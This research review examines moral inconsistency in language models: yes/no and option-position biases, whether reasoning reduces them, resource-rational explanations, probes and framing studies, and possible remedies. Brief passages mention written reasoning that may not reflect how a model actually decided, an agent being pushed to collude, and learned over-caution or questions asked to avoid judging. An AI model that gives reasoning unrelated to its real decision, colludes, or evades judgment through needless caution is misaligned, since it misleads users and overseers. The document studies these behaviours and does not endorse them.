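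A better test would change only the stakes. In the problem where two people divide ten tokens, each token could be worth $1 to one person and $2 to the other in one version, and $100,000 and $200,000 in the second. The fair bargain is five tokens each in both versions, and the arithmetic is equally easy. A model that saves effort when little is at stake should reason less about the small sums, whereas a model whose training rewarded accuracy and brevity regardless of importance should reason for about the same length in both. But a model might write more about the large sums only because it is copying people, who tend to write more about serious matters. Researchers would therefore also have to check whether the extra reasoning made the model's answers more accurate, using versions of the problem hard enough to get wrong.

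## Does more reasoning make moral judgments more consistent?

If a model contradicts itself because it is saving effort, it should do so less often when additional reasoning carries little penalty or when the instructions require it. A bias that comes from post-training or the answer format would not necessarily shrink under these conditions.

If reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent, that would not prove the model had been judging carelessly, because reasoning might change only the answer and not the judgment. Suppose the model writes "I would help the patient" before it answers "Do you oppose the doctor helping?" It then only has to match its answer to that sentence. This could remove the contradiction even if the model had judged the case just as well without reasoning.

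### What happened when models reasoned

Huang ran most of his models both with and without reasoning, and found that turning reasoning on often produced little or none. With reasoning on low, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically wrote seven. Only the maximum setting made it reason at length, with a median of 656 tokens. So when a bias persists at a low setting, the model may simply not have reasoned.

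The table shows how reasoning changed the answers to yes-or-no questions. A negative contrast means the answers leaned towards "no" or the last option, so a positive change brings it closer to zero. The token counts are medians for these questions only.

| Model and reasoning setting | Reasoning tokens | Contrast with reasoning off | Change in contrast | Part due to the word | Part due to position |
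|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | 443 | −0.91 | +0.70 | +0.52 | +0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 8,000-token budget | 611 | −0.74 | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 181 | −0.32 | +0.28 | +0.17 | +0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8,000-token budget | 7 | −0.27 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | 570 | −0.27 | +0.06 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 68 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
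| GPT-5.6-Luna, high | 0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

The large biases of Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 all shrank with more reasoning, as an effort-based explanation predicts. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for the last option but left the preference for the word "no" in place. That comparison is less reliable than the others because Huang collected the maximum-effort answers about two weeks later, when the model's behaviour may have changed, and only 31% of the planned sets were complete.

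Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last option also fell by about half with the 8,000-token budget, although it typically wrote only seven reasoning tokens. That is hardly enough for a moral argument, so the drop probably did not come from weighing the case more carefully.

GPT-5.4 mini had almost no yes-no bias with reasoning off, but leaned towards "yes" with reasoning set to low (+0.19) or high (+0.11). If the model had been consistent without reasoning only because the questions were easy, extra reasoning should not have introduced a bias.

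GPT-5.6-Luna's contrast stayed the same at every reasoning setting, while its preference for affirming a question with letters as labels fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Huang concludes that reasoning improved one component without affecting the overall contrast. But on the high setting, Luna wrote no reasoning on 62% of the yes-or-no questions, compared with 21% of the questions with letters. The contrast may have stayed flat because Luna often wrote no reasoning on the yes-or-no questions. The dilemmas were the same in both formats, so the stakes cannot explain the difference in effort. Matching a verdict to an arbitrary letter takes an extra step, which may have prompted Luna to reason more.

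### Did the judgment change?

Ratings show whether a model's stance changed along with its answers. For Opus 5, maximum reasoning moved the stance by only 0.06 per dilemma on the 2-unit scale, while the yes-no contrast almost disappeared. Sonnet 4.5's ratings and free-text decisions showed a fairly stable stance even with reasoning off. These models seem to have had enough computation to reach a judgment but too little to turn it into the right answer word.

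High reasoning moved the GPT models' stances towards the cost-benefit course by an average of 0.10 for GPT-5.5 and about 0.19 for GPT-5.4 mini and Luna. A theory in which following rules takes less effort than weighing outcomes predicts a shift in this direction. But the Claude models showed no such shift on average, and a changed stance is not necessarily more consistent.

Reasoning can also make a bias matter in fewer cases without weakening it in the closest ones. In Huang's fitted curves for Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced the offset towards "no" from 0.42 to 0.17, but it reduced the width of the curve by a slightly larger proportion, from 0.38 to 0.14. For a dilemma with a stance of 0.5, reversing the question changes support for the cost-benefit course by about 36 percentage points without reasoning and 8 with it. At a stance of 0, the change is about 50 points without reasoning and 54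 with it. Like the larger biases in close cases, this pattern fits both a resource-rational agent and a model with a fixed preference.

### Biases that reasoning did not reduce

The clearest negative result comes from outside ethics. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 cases about managers' decisions, none of them moral dilemmas. Each case had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six biases, including framing and anchoring (a pull towards an irrelevant number). The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Kraishan collected 12,350 answers. The score for each bias is

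*s* = *k*(μ_T − μ_C)/(*n* − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the trigger, *n* is the number of points on the scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If the average on an 11-point scale moves by two points in that direction, the score is 0.2.

Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered without reasoning. Their average bias, ignoring direction, was 0.03 larger (95% interval −0.01 to 0.07). The comparison models had average biases of about 0.25, so a large overall reduction is unlikely.

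Kraishan also tested whether the same model did better with more reasoning, but the requested budgets often failed to control how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 reasoning tokens at every budget above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking version wrote more than 1,000 even with a budget of zero. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its reasoning enough for a useful comparison, from none to averages of 437, 575 and 620 tokens, and the size of its biases stayed about the same across that range.

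Haiku 4.5 wrote a similar amount in Huang's experiment, where reasoning reduced its yes-no contrast by about 40%. The difference therefore seems to come from the kind of bias, not the amount of reasoning. A model can check whether "no" matches the decision it has just written down. But an irrelevant number can influence the estimate itself, and then the reasoning may be consistent with the biased answer.

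Some of Kraishan's scores may not measure errors. Kraishan treats the two versions of each case as equivalent, but suggests that a model maximising expected value would produce the large shift in the loss-aversion cases. Such a model would give the same answer to equivalent versions, so the loss-aversion versions may differ in substance. If they do, better reasoning should not remove the shift. Kraishan also used only five cases for each bias, so the results for individual biases are uncertain.

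*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) found little inconsistency for reasoning to remove. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs, with or without reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were each consistent on all ten pairs without reasoning and on nine with it.

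Madur also varied details such as a person's race, religion or age in ten other scenarios. Reasoning reduced the number of scenarios with conflicting verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Madur recommends reasoning for applications where fairness matters, but a net reduction of four scenarios across three models is weak support for that advice.

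### Reasons given before and after a verdict

A change in a model's stated reasons might show that it has changed its moral strategy. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied this with 640 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. The model reasoned before choosing in some runs and explained its choice afterward in others.

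Another model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving more lives or saving people who will contribute more to society. The other eight were deontological, appealing to duties, rights or rules, such as treating every life as equal. Consequentialist reasons made up about 62% of the explanations written after a choice and 53% of the reasoning written before one. Samway and colleagues describe reasoning before the choice as mainly deontological, but their overall average is close to an even split.

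When the models reasoned before choosing, they cited consequences less often but chose to save the larger group more often. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first.

A deontological reason can support saving the larger group. For example, if every life counts equally, five criminals have a stronger claim than one doctor. Models that cited equality more often tended to save more people. Counting consequentialist and deontological reasons is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model weighed outcomes or followed a rule.

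Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to choose first relies on learned associations, such as valuing doctors above criminals, and then justifies the choice by its consequences. This is plausible, but the models also made different choices in the two conditions, which could itself change the reasons they gave. A model that has saved one doctor instead of five criminals cannot easily cite the number of lives saved, but it can cite the doctor's future contribution, which counts as a consequentialist reason.

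In a comparison of six models trained to reason with similar ordinary models, the reasoning models chose to save the larger group more often in all six pairs and cited consequences more in five. However, the paired models also differed in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extra computation.

### Does the written reasoning show how the model decided?

Written reasoning can influence a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed more than a fifth of verdicts by asking for the explanation first, and in Samway and colleagues' study, models also made different choices when they reasoned first. But a model may continue to write arguments after its answer is effectively fixed. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) studies this by tracking the predicted answer as the reasoning gets longer.

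In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with the models' internal activity. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answer from that activity partway through the reasoning. A separate model read the same unfinished text and judged whether it indicated an answer yet.

On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, well before it was apparent from the text. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy rose more gradually as the models reasoned, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose in step with what could be inferred from the text. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on the recall questions and up to 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Passages where a model backtracked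 or reconsidered appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift.

A model may recall its verdict on a familiar moral dilemma, such as the trolley problem, but have to work out its verdict on an unfamiliar one, such as a quarrel between neighbours. Researchers could test this by using probes to predict the verdict before the written reasoning begins. If the predictions were accurate, the written reasoning could not have produced the verdict, although the model might still have weighed the outcomes internally.

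Moral writing can also be a learned style. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified responses from 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the responses fell into the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people, and the stage hardly varied between dilemmas. Language this uniform gives little information about how a model handled a particular case.

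Kasat and colleagues also report that some models chose actions typical of a lower stage than their stated reasons. This is weaker evidence that the reasons were false, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not actions. Two people might both steal a drug for a dying spouse, one out of respect for life and the other because they expect gratitude.

Models are also unreliable at naming their own strategies. Madur asked models to label the ethical theory behind each verdict. Turning reasoning on changed the label in 9% to 19% of scenarios but the verdict in only 1% to 9%. The labels also varied in 4% to 22% of scenarios when Madur repeated the same prompt, so reasoning may have caused few of the label changes. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, points out a further problem with closed models, whose available traces tend to be generated summaries of the reasoning and not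 the reasoning itself.

### Which inconsistencies behave like a shortage of effort?

The preference for options in a particular position is the best candidate for a resource-rational explanation, because it weakened in all four Claude models that wrote appreciable reasoning. The preference for the word "no" is a less certain candidate, because it weakened in three of those models but persisted in Sonnet 4.6. In both cases, the missing effort seems to be in choosing an answer more than in making the moral judgment. A shift from simple rules to virtual bargaining would not explain why seven tokens of reasoning can halve a preference for the last option.

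GPT-5.4 mini's new lean towards "yes" and the anchoring in Kraishan's cases do not look like results of too little effort. Firmer verdicts also do not reduce every moral framing effect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on its own moral arguments committed firmly to verdicts when the order changed, but it accepted the user's framing more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%).

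Changing a story's point of view flipped about a quarter of the model verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, and these results don't show how reasoning influences that effect. The point of view affects how a model assesses the story, so checking the final answer word would not correct the effect. Running the same retellings with reasoning on and off would show whether more reasoning corrects it.

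## Can a resource-rational explanation be told apart from its rivals, and does it predict new failures?

More reasoning can reduce a bias for several reasons, so the reduction alone does not show which explanation is right. The table lists five explanations of why a model contradicts itself when someone reverses a question, and what each predicts for four changes. "Higher stakes" means both options matter more but the balance between them stays the same.

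| Explanation | Higher stakes | More reasoning tokens | Letters instead of "yes" and "no" | Base and chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economising on effort | Fewer contradictions, if the model controls its own effort | Fewer contradictions | Little change | Stakes matter only where training rewarded saving effort |
| Learned answer probabilities | No change | Fewer contradictions only if reasoning makes the case clearer | The lean towards "no" disappears, though a lean towards one letter may replace it | Bias in both if it comes from ordinary text, in the chat model only if it comes from ratings |
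| Response-form bias | No change | Fewer contradictions once the model has written down a decision | The pull of the word disappears, while pulls of position and affirmative role remain | No prediction without a theory of where the bias came from |
| Caution or refusal learned in post-training | More refusals and negative verdicts | Unclear, since reasoning may bring up more grounds for caution | No change, because caution concerns the verdict | Chat model only |
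| Inference about what the asker wants | No change, unless the stakes alter what the question suggests | Little change, or a larger effect | No change, because the question still says "approve" or "oppose" | Stronger in the chat model |

A learned preference for the word "no" could cause a response-form bias, so both explanations may be true of the same model. Other pairs of explanations conflict. If caution were the cause, a model should lean towards the negative verdict even when it answers with letters, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do. GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, possibly because it took "Do you approve?" as a sign that the asker hoped for approval. If so, telling it that a computer chose the wording at random should weaken the tendency.

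### Why close cases cannot settle the question

Contradictions are most common in close cases, as several of these explanations predict. In Huang's formula, the log odds of favouring an act are θ/*s* ± *m*/*s*, where θ/*s* is the stance term and *m*/*s* is the offset. If the model relies on learned answer probabilities, θ/*s* can be read as the evidence and *m*/*s* as the prior. But *m*/*s* can also be read as a meaningless pull towards a word. Both readings give the same equation, so the pattern of answers to reversed questions cannot tell them apart.

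The effect of reasoning is equally ambiguous. In Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced the offset and the width by similar proportions, so *m*/*s* barely changed (from −1.11 to −1.21, a prior of roughly 3 to 1 for "no" both times). This could mean that reasoning weakened the pull, or that it left the prior unchanged and strengthened the evidence.

An agent that saves effort would also contradict itself mainly in close cases. Suppose careful thought takes effort equivalent to 6 units of value and always finds the better option, while following a cue such as the answer word takes no effort and is right half the time. If the better option is worth *d* more than the other, following the cue loses *d*/2 on average, so thinking is worthwhile only when *d* is above 12. But if everything at stake becomes ten times as large, a difference of 5 becomes 50 and the agent should start to think, whereas a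 fixed prior or pull has the same effect as before, provided that the model's stance has not changed.

Factual questions raise the same problem. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were most biased towards negative answers when they lacked the relevant knowledge, and described this as a shortcut. A learned prior towards negative answers would produce the same pattern. Prompting the models to reason step by step made the bias worse, which is hard to explain if the bias comes from a shortage of effort.

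### Can any result count against the theory?

The usual objection to resource-rational models is that a theorist can make any behaviour optimal by choosing the right costs. If the theorist infers the costs from the behaviour, no behaviour can refute the theory. In the earlier example, a person should switch from the rule to virtual bargaining once the stakes exceed 20. If someone still follows the rule when the stakes are 100, the theorist can conclude that the cost of bargaining for this person is at least 26 units instead of 6. If they still follow it at 1,000, the theorist can raise that minimum to 251.

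The theorist can also adjust the goal, and an answer that fails by one goal may succeed by another. The goal could be a fair bargain, the best overall consequences (as Lieder and colleagues suggest), or, for a language model, high ratings.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) shows how much freedom this leaves a theorist. On plain questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no", but more than half of the variation in the size of the lean depended on the particular combination. A theorist could say that some languages are harder for some models to process and give each combination its own level of difficulty, which would reproduce the whole pattern without predicting any of it.

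Defenders can answer the objection by measuring resource use separately and publishing their predictions before they see the answers. This is easier with language models than with people. Researchers can count reasoning tokens and run the same model on the same dilemma under many token limits, and the model won't remember earlier attempts. The results would show how much each extra token improves consistency.

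Researchers could also train several copies of a model with the method of De Sabbata and colleagues, varying only the penalty per reasoning token. If contradictions come from saving effort, the copies with higher penalties should reason less and contradict themselves more, by an amount that the researchers could calculate from the measured benefit of reasoning. If those copies reasoned less but stayed just as consistent, the explanation would be wrong for that model.

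Such a failure would count against one model of behaviour, with its stated goal and costs, but it would not refute the general idea that minds economise. Researchers can judge that idea only by how well its specific models predict.

### A forecast for ten new dilemmas

Huang made an advance prediction of this kind, although his model has no term for effort. He used the two-parameter curve (*m* and *s*) he had fitted to Haiku 4.5's answers to the original dilemmas with reasoning off, and applied it to ten new dilemmas. Five came from earlier research, and he wrote the other five about AI, on subjects such as transplants and parole.

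Huang measured Haiku's stance on each dilemma by its ratings of the options. He used these ratings and the old curve to calculate how much the answer word and its position should affect the yes-or-no answers. He saved the predictions with a cryptographic fingerprint before decoding any of those answers. He did not use an outside timestamp, so the evidence for this order comes from his own records.

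| Average bias | Predicted from the curve | Observed | Average in the original dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the word | −0.44 | −0.49 | −0.40 |
| Pull of position | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.33 |

Both predicted averages were close. For position, however, it would have been more accurate to assume that the average had stayed the same.

The curve was much worse at predicting individual dilemmas. The correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. Haiku had almost the same stance in two of the dilemmas (0.48 and 0.53), so the curve predicted almost the same effect of the word (−0.37 and −0.35), but the observed effects were −0.67 and −0.17. Across all ten dilemmas, the predicted effect of the word was off by 0.135 on average. Predicting the old average for every dilemma would have been off by about 0.155, so knowing the stance helped very little.

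All ten dilemmas were fairly close for Haiku, which made the test less demanding. None of them could test the curve's most distinctive prediction, that the bias nearly vanishes when the stance is strong.

Huang predicted that Haiku would contradict itself on dilemmas outside the original set, and roughly how often. But his curve describes the bias without explaining it. A resource-rational model would have to explain it, perhaps by using stakes that people had rated beforehand to predict differences in the word's effect, which was four times as strong in one dilemma as in another.

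### An experiment that crosses stakes, wording and effort

A decisive experiment would need many new dilemmas, each with a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. For example, a clerk could break a promise to one customer to protect another, which might cost the first customer $10 and save the second $20, or cost $10,000 and save $20,000. The model would rate both versions, and researchers would keep only the pairs on which it took the same stance. They would then collect a second round of ratings to check that the match was not luck. With 18 dilemmas, Huang's 95% interval for the word's effect on Haiku ran from −0.49 to −0.31. Four times as many dilemmas would roughly halve the interval's width.

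Each version would appear with "approve" and "oppose", with the options in both orders, and with letters as well as words. Researchers would cross these wordings with four levels of effort:

- The model answers at once.
- It writes one sentence stating its decision, then answers.
- It reasons for a fixed number of tokens, then answers.
- It reasons for as long as it likes, then answers.

Commercial models often don't keep to the budget a user requests, so the fixed condition requires open-weight models, where researchers can cut off or extend the reasoning.

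If the model economises on effort, it should reason longer about the high-stakes versions, and contradict itself less on them, when it can choose how long to reason. When the number of tokens is fixed, the stakes should have little effect on how often it contradicts itself. To rule out mere imitation of how people write about serious matters, the experiment should include serious cases where extra reasoning does not help, as measured with fixed token budgets. A model that economises on effort would not reason longer about those cases.

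If the inconsistency comes from a learned prior, the stakes should have no effect at any level of effort, and reasoning should help only as far as it strengthens the model's stance. If it comes from a response-form bias, writing one sentence should help almost as much as reasoning at length. Answering with letters instead of words should also remove the bias toward a particular word.

If the model is being cautious, it should refuse more often and give more negative verdicts when the stakes are high, even with letters and a fixed number of tokens. If it is guessing what the asker wants, the contradictions should persist under all these changes but shrink when the prompt explains that the wording is random. One model could produce several of these results, and the design would then show how much each cause contributes.

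The nearest existing experiment, Chandramouli and Gernand's *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), varied the information available to a model rather than its reasoning. It used four scenarios similar to the disease problem, each described in terms of gains and in terms of losses. Seven cards held further details, and a model could open at most zero, two, three or four of them before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The researchers completed a written plan before most of the runs, which set 10 percentage points as the threshold for a practically important gap between the gain and loss wordings.

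Without cards, the gap ranged from 27 to 79 points. It was smaller with two cards in all six models. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points without cards to 4 with four cards, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards and then rose to 66 with four. If the wording mattered only because the models knew too little, GPT-4o-mini's gap should not have grown again.

The smaller gaps also do not show that information corrected the bias, because most cards gave reasons against the gamble. Models already chose the safe option nearly every time when the wording was about gains, so these reasons could affect mainly their answers about losses, which would narrow the gap. The models also opened almost every card they were allowed, but opening a card carried no penalty, so this does not show whether they would save effort. The experiment did not vary the stakes independently of the scenario.

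### What model internals could add

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the word "oppose" changes a model's judgment or only its choice of answer, but evidence from inside the model could help. Researchers could train a probe to detect which course of action the model favours, then ask the model both questions. If the answers conflicted but the probe indicated the same course both times, the contradiction probably arose after the judgment. If the probe's prediction changed too, the wording may have changed the judgment.

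However, a probe might only detect the word "oppose". Ku and colleagues list activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, among the methods for studying how a network carries out a computation. If copying the activity that the probe reads also changed the answer, this would be much stronger evidence that the activity helps produce the answer.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the network framing takes effect. They rewrote scenarios to emphasise values that favoured the option a model had rejected. In moral dilemmas, this flipped 33% to 43% of decisions by three small open models, compared with 12% to 14% for ordinary paraphrases. Vivid language did not flip many more decisions than paraphrasing did. Emphasising short-term or long-term consequences had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only one of the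 three models.

Hwang and colleagues then applied the logit lens, a method that converts the activity at each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if the model had to answer at that point. The cases that flipped separated sharply from the others in the middle to final layers, and they conclude that framing takes effect late. But the two groups have to differ by the end, because they are defined by whether the answer changed. Only the layer where they begin to separate is informative, and the logit lens can miss an earlier change that does not yet affect the token scores. Some of the rewriting also seems to change the facts, as when "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate".

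Observing that a neuron is active does not show that it influences the model's answer. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded the most active neurons while the model answered 54 moral prompts. Some had descriptions related to the setting, such as levers in trolley cases. This could mean that the setting shapes the judgment, or only that the prompt mentions a lever. Dasdan and colleagues also list learned caution as a possible explanation for some verdicts, and say that their data cannot separate these explanations.

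Other studies change a model's internal activity and observe the effect. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) links these models' bias towards "yes" to excessive attention to system input in late layers. Redirecting this attention changed some answers from "yes" to "no". Similar evidence for moral questions would support an explanation based on response form. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies patterns of activity associated with moral concerns such as care, and strengthens or weakens them to test their effect on moral behaviour. Combining the two approaches could test whether the word "oppose" affects the answer through patterns related to moral concerns or through those that select the answer word.

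A framing effect may not have a single location, though. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), an AI agent received requests to collude that emphasised either losses or gains. Adding a pattern derived from agents' own decisions made the agent 14 percentage points more likely to agree than adding random patterns did. The paper still concludes that the framing effect builds up over the conversation rather than lying in one pattern at the moment of decision.

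None of these studies tests whether a model saves effort. To test this, researchers could look for activity inside the model that tracks how much is at stake, then strengthen it while the model considers a trivial case. If the model then reasoned longer and contradicted itself less, that would be direct evidence that its estimate of the stakes controls its effort. If only the tone of its answer became graver, the activity would probably reflect a style of writing about serious matters.

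## Which inconsistencies should be corrected, and which corrections work?

Knowing why a model contradicts itself would show developers what to change, but they also need a way to tell errors from reasonable changes of judgment before they choose a remedy. A person who revises a judgment after learning a new fact is inconsistent in a sense, and developers would want a model to keep that ability.

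### When is a change of verdict an error?

In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency is sometimes justified and desirable under each. They propose keeping consistency as a norm but allowing a model to depart from it when there is a recognizable moral or contextual reason and the model makes that reason transparent. Researchers usually assume that models should be morally consistent, and the paper criticises recent benchmarks for treating consistency as good without qualification.

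Some of the shifts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found could meet both conditions. The models they tested blamed a man more often when he expressed no doubt about how he had treated his girlfriend, and a model could openly give his lack of doubt as its reason. It could also explain that it comforted one narrator because he wanted support and judged another because he wanted a verdict.

The contradictory answers about the doctor cannot meet these requirements. "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" are about the same doctor, patient and illness. To be transparent, the model would have to tell the user that it advised against helping because the question contained the word "approve", which nobody would accept as a moral reason. The order of "yes" and "no" in a prompt is an even worse reason. So Stenseke and colleagues' argument does not justify a change in judgment caused by switching between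 equivalent wordings.

Deciding when two wordings are equivalent is harder. Sher and McKenzie's test is whether they convey the same information. A doctor's choice of words can convey extra information, so a model that changes its answer in response is not making a mistake. The same change is an error if a program filled in the wording from a template. A model may also have no settled judgment about a close case and could reasonably answer either way, but it should tell the user that the case is close instead of just answering "no".

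Some patterns of answers are hard to defend even when the facts change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which tests nine models as agents in three simulated dilemmas, includes a requirement called monotonicity. As the stakes rise along a single scale, a model may keep its verdict or change it at some threshold, but it may not then change it back. Suppose an agent can prevent a financial loss by breaking a promise. It may keep the promise when the loss is $100 and break it when the loss is $1,000. If it then keeps the promise when the loss is $10,000, at least one of these choices is wrong, wherever the right threshold lies.

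In a similar test, MINT Research had models compare a series of increasingly large benefits with one fixed alternative. The models' rankings were monotonic only 59.5% of the time on average. In one series, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between human happiness and saving an alligator from death. At two points, increasing the happiness made the model less likely to choose it. Some of these reversals may be noise, because each level had only 20 trials. When a model chooses each option about half the time, chance alone typically moves the result of 20 trials by about 11 percentage points.

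Models can also contradict themselves in the principles they state. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory and what is possible. In one example, one response treated equal distribution among several branches as a strict obligation, while another said that favouring the busiest branches could be justified, even though it would reduce equal access. These claims conflict, but the prompts had drawn attention to different benefits. The model may have been right to respond to those benefits and wrong only to call the obligation strict. In that case, the correction should add the exception to the stated principle, because forcing both responses to the same verdict would make the model worse.

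### Is a bias ever worth keeping?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove cognitive biases at all and reject the assumption that biases only harm thinking. For example, a physician may quote a survival rate or a mortality rate depending on the available alternatives, which can give the patient something to rely on while deciding.

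Dentella and colleagues also argue that a model without biases would not be neutral. Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians and could swerve and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction will hit the three, but removing that bias still requires some view about whom the car should hit. They conclude that whoever decides which biases to remove is also deciding which outcomes are best. They extend this reasoning to biases found only in language models, including the yes-no bias.

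The reasoning is convincing for omission bias, because nobody can correct it without deciding whether causing a death is worse than allowing one. It is much weaker for yes-no bias, because a developer can remove the model's bias toward the word "yes" or "no" without changing its stance. In Huang's formula, this means setting the offset *m* to zero and leaving θ unchanged.

The formula also shows how the bias affects the quality of advice. A model with a stance of 0.5 in favour of an act, a width of 0.3 and an offset of 0.4 towards "no" will favour the act 58% of the time when "yes" means favouring it and 95% of the time when "no" does, for an average of 77%. Without the offset, it would favour the act 84% of the time with either phrasing. If the stance is right and users use both phrasings equally often, the bias reduces the share of good advice by about 7 percentage points. If the stance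 is wrong, the bias reduces the share of bad advice by the same amount, but answering some questions at random would also reduce it.

Dentella and colleagues suggest that developers could keep a bias if it works well in practice. A bias towards "no" might pass that test if people mostly ask "Should I do this?" about things they should not do, because the question itself would then be evidence against the act. Establishing this would require comparing real users' questions with the advice that turns out to be right. Even then, the bias would not be justified when an experimenter or a template chose the wording. It is also hard to think of any setting in which a preference for the last option on a list would help.

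### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy that works for one cause of inconsistency may do nothing for another. The table lists each likely cause and the evidence that would point to it.

| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of an answer word, label or position | The lean changes when the answers have different labels or a different order | Let the model answer in its own words, or ask in both directions and both orders | A combined answer may not describe what the model does in one conversation |
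| Preference learned in post-training | The chat model has it and the base model does not | Train on pairs of equivalent questions | The model may become consistently wrong |
| Too little computation | Contradictions become rarer as the model reasons more | Give the model more room to reason | The model may not use it, or may reason from a bad premise |
| Missing facts that the wording seems to supply | The shift shrinks when the prompt states those facts | Have the model ask for them | The model may ask questions to avoid judging |
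| A moral view, such as that killing is worse than letting die | The pattern persists in every format | None until someone decides whether the view is mistaken | A correction may impose the developer's ethics |

Changing the answer format takes the least work. Free-text answers avoid the bias toward particular fixed answer words, and most people who want moral advice don't need a one-word reply. If software needs a yes or no, developers can have it pose the question in both directions, with the options in both orders, which takes four calls to the model instead of one. If the answers conflict, the software can refer the case to a person.

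Combining answers has a drawback, though. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' choices between moral values are transitive, meaning that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Combining a model's responses produced a transitive ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model compares care, fairness and loyalty in pairs on three occasions:

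- On Monday it picks care over fairness, fairness over loyalty, and loyalty over care, which is a cycle.
- On Tuesday its choices put care above loyalty and loyalty above fairness.
- On Wednesday they put fairness above care and care above loyalty.

Care beats fairness, fairness beats loyalty, and care beats loyalty, each on two days out of three. The majority ranking is therefore care, fairness, loyalty, which the model did not produce on any day. A developer could reasonably use the majority ranking to reach a decision, but a user who talks to the model once will not get that ranking.

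If the bias comes from post-training, developers can try to train it away. Some evidence suggests that post-training makes models less consistent. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, Moore and colleagues (2024) asked large open models and GPT-4o about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. The models were relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations, but base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models were also less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others, such as women's rights.

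*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train for consistency directly. Pres and colleagues point out that many failures are hard or impossible to detect without comparing a model's responses to different inputs. Maier had raised the same problem with ratings, since a rater who sees only one answer cannot penalize its contradiction with another. Pres and colleagues also observe that many existing techniques, for goals as different as factual coherence and resistance to adversarial prompts, are special cases of one procedure for optimizing consistency.

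For the doctor, a developer could train the model on both questions together and maximise

*r*(*y*₁) + *r*(*y*₂) − λ*D*,

where *r*(*y*₁) and *r*(*y*₂) are the ratings of the two answers, *D* is 1 if they contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose raters give "no" 0.6 and "yes" 0.5, whichever question they see. Two noes score 1.2 before the penalty, while one yes and one no score 1.1. Any penalty above 0.1 therefore removes the incentive to answer "no" twice. But the model scores 1.1 whether it consistently supports helping or consistently opposes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to choose the better of the two.

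Itamar Pres also co-wrote the paper by Stenseke and colleagues. The two proposals are compatible as long as developers penalise a model for giving different answers only when the questions deserve the same answer. Penalising different answers to cases with different facts would train the model to ignore those facts.

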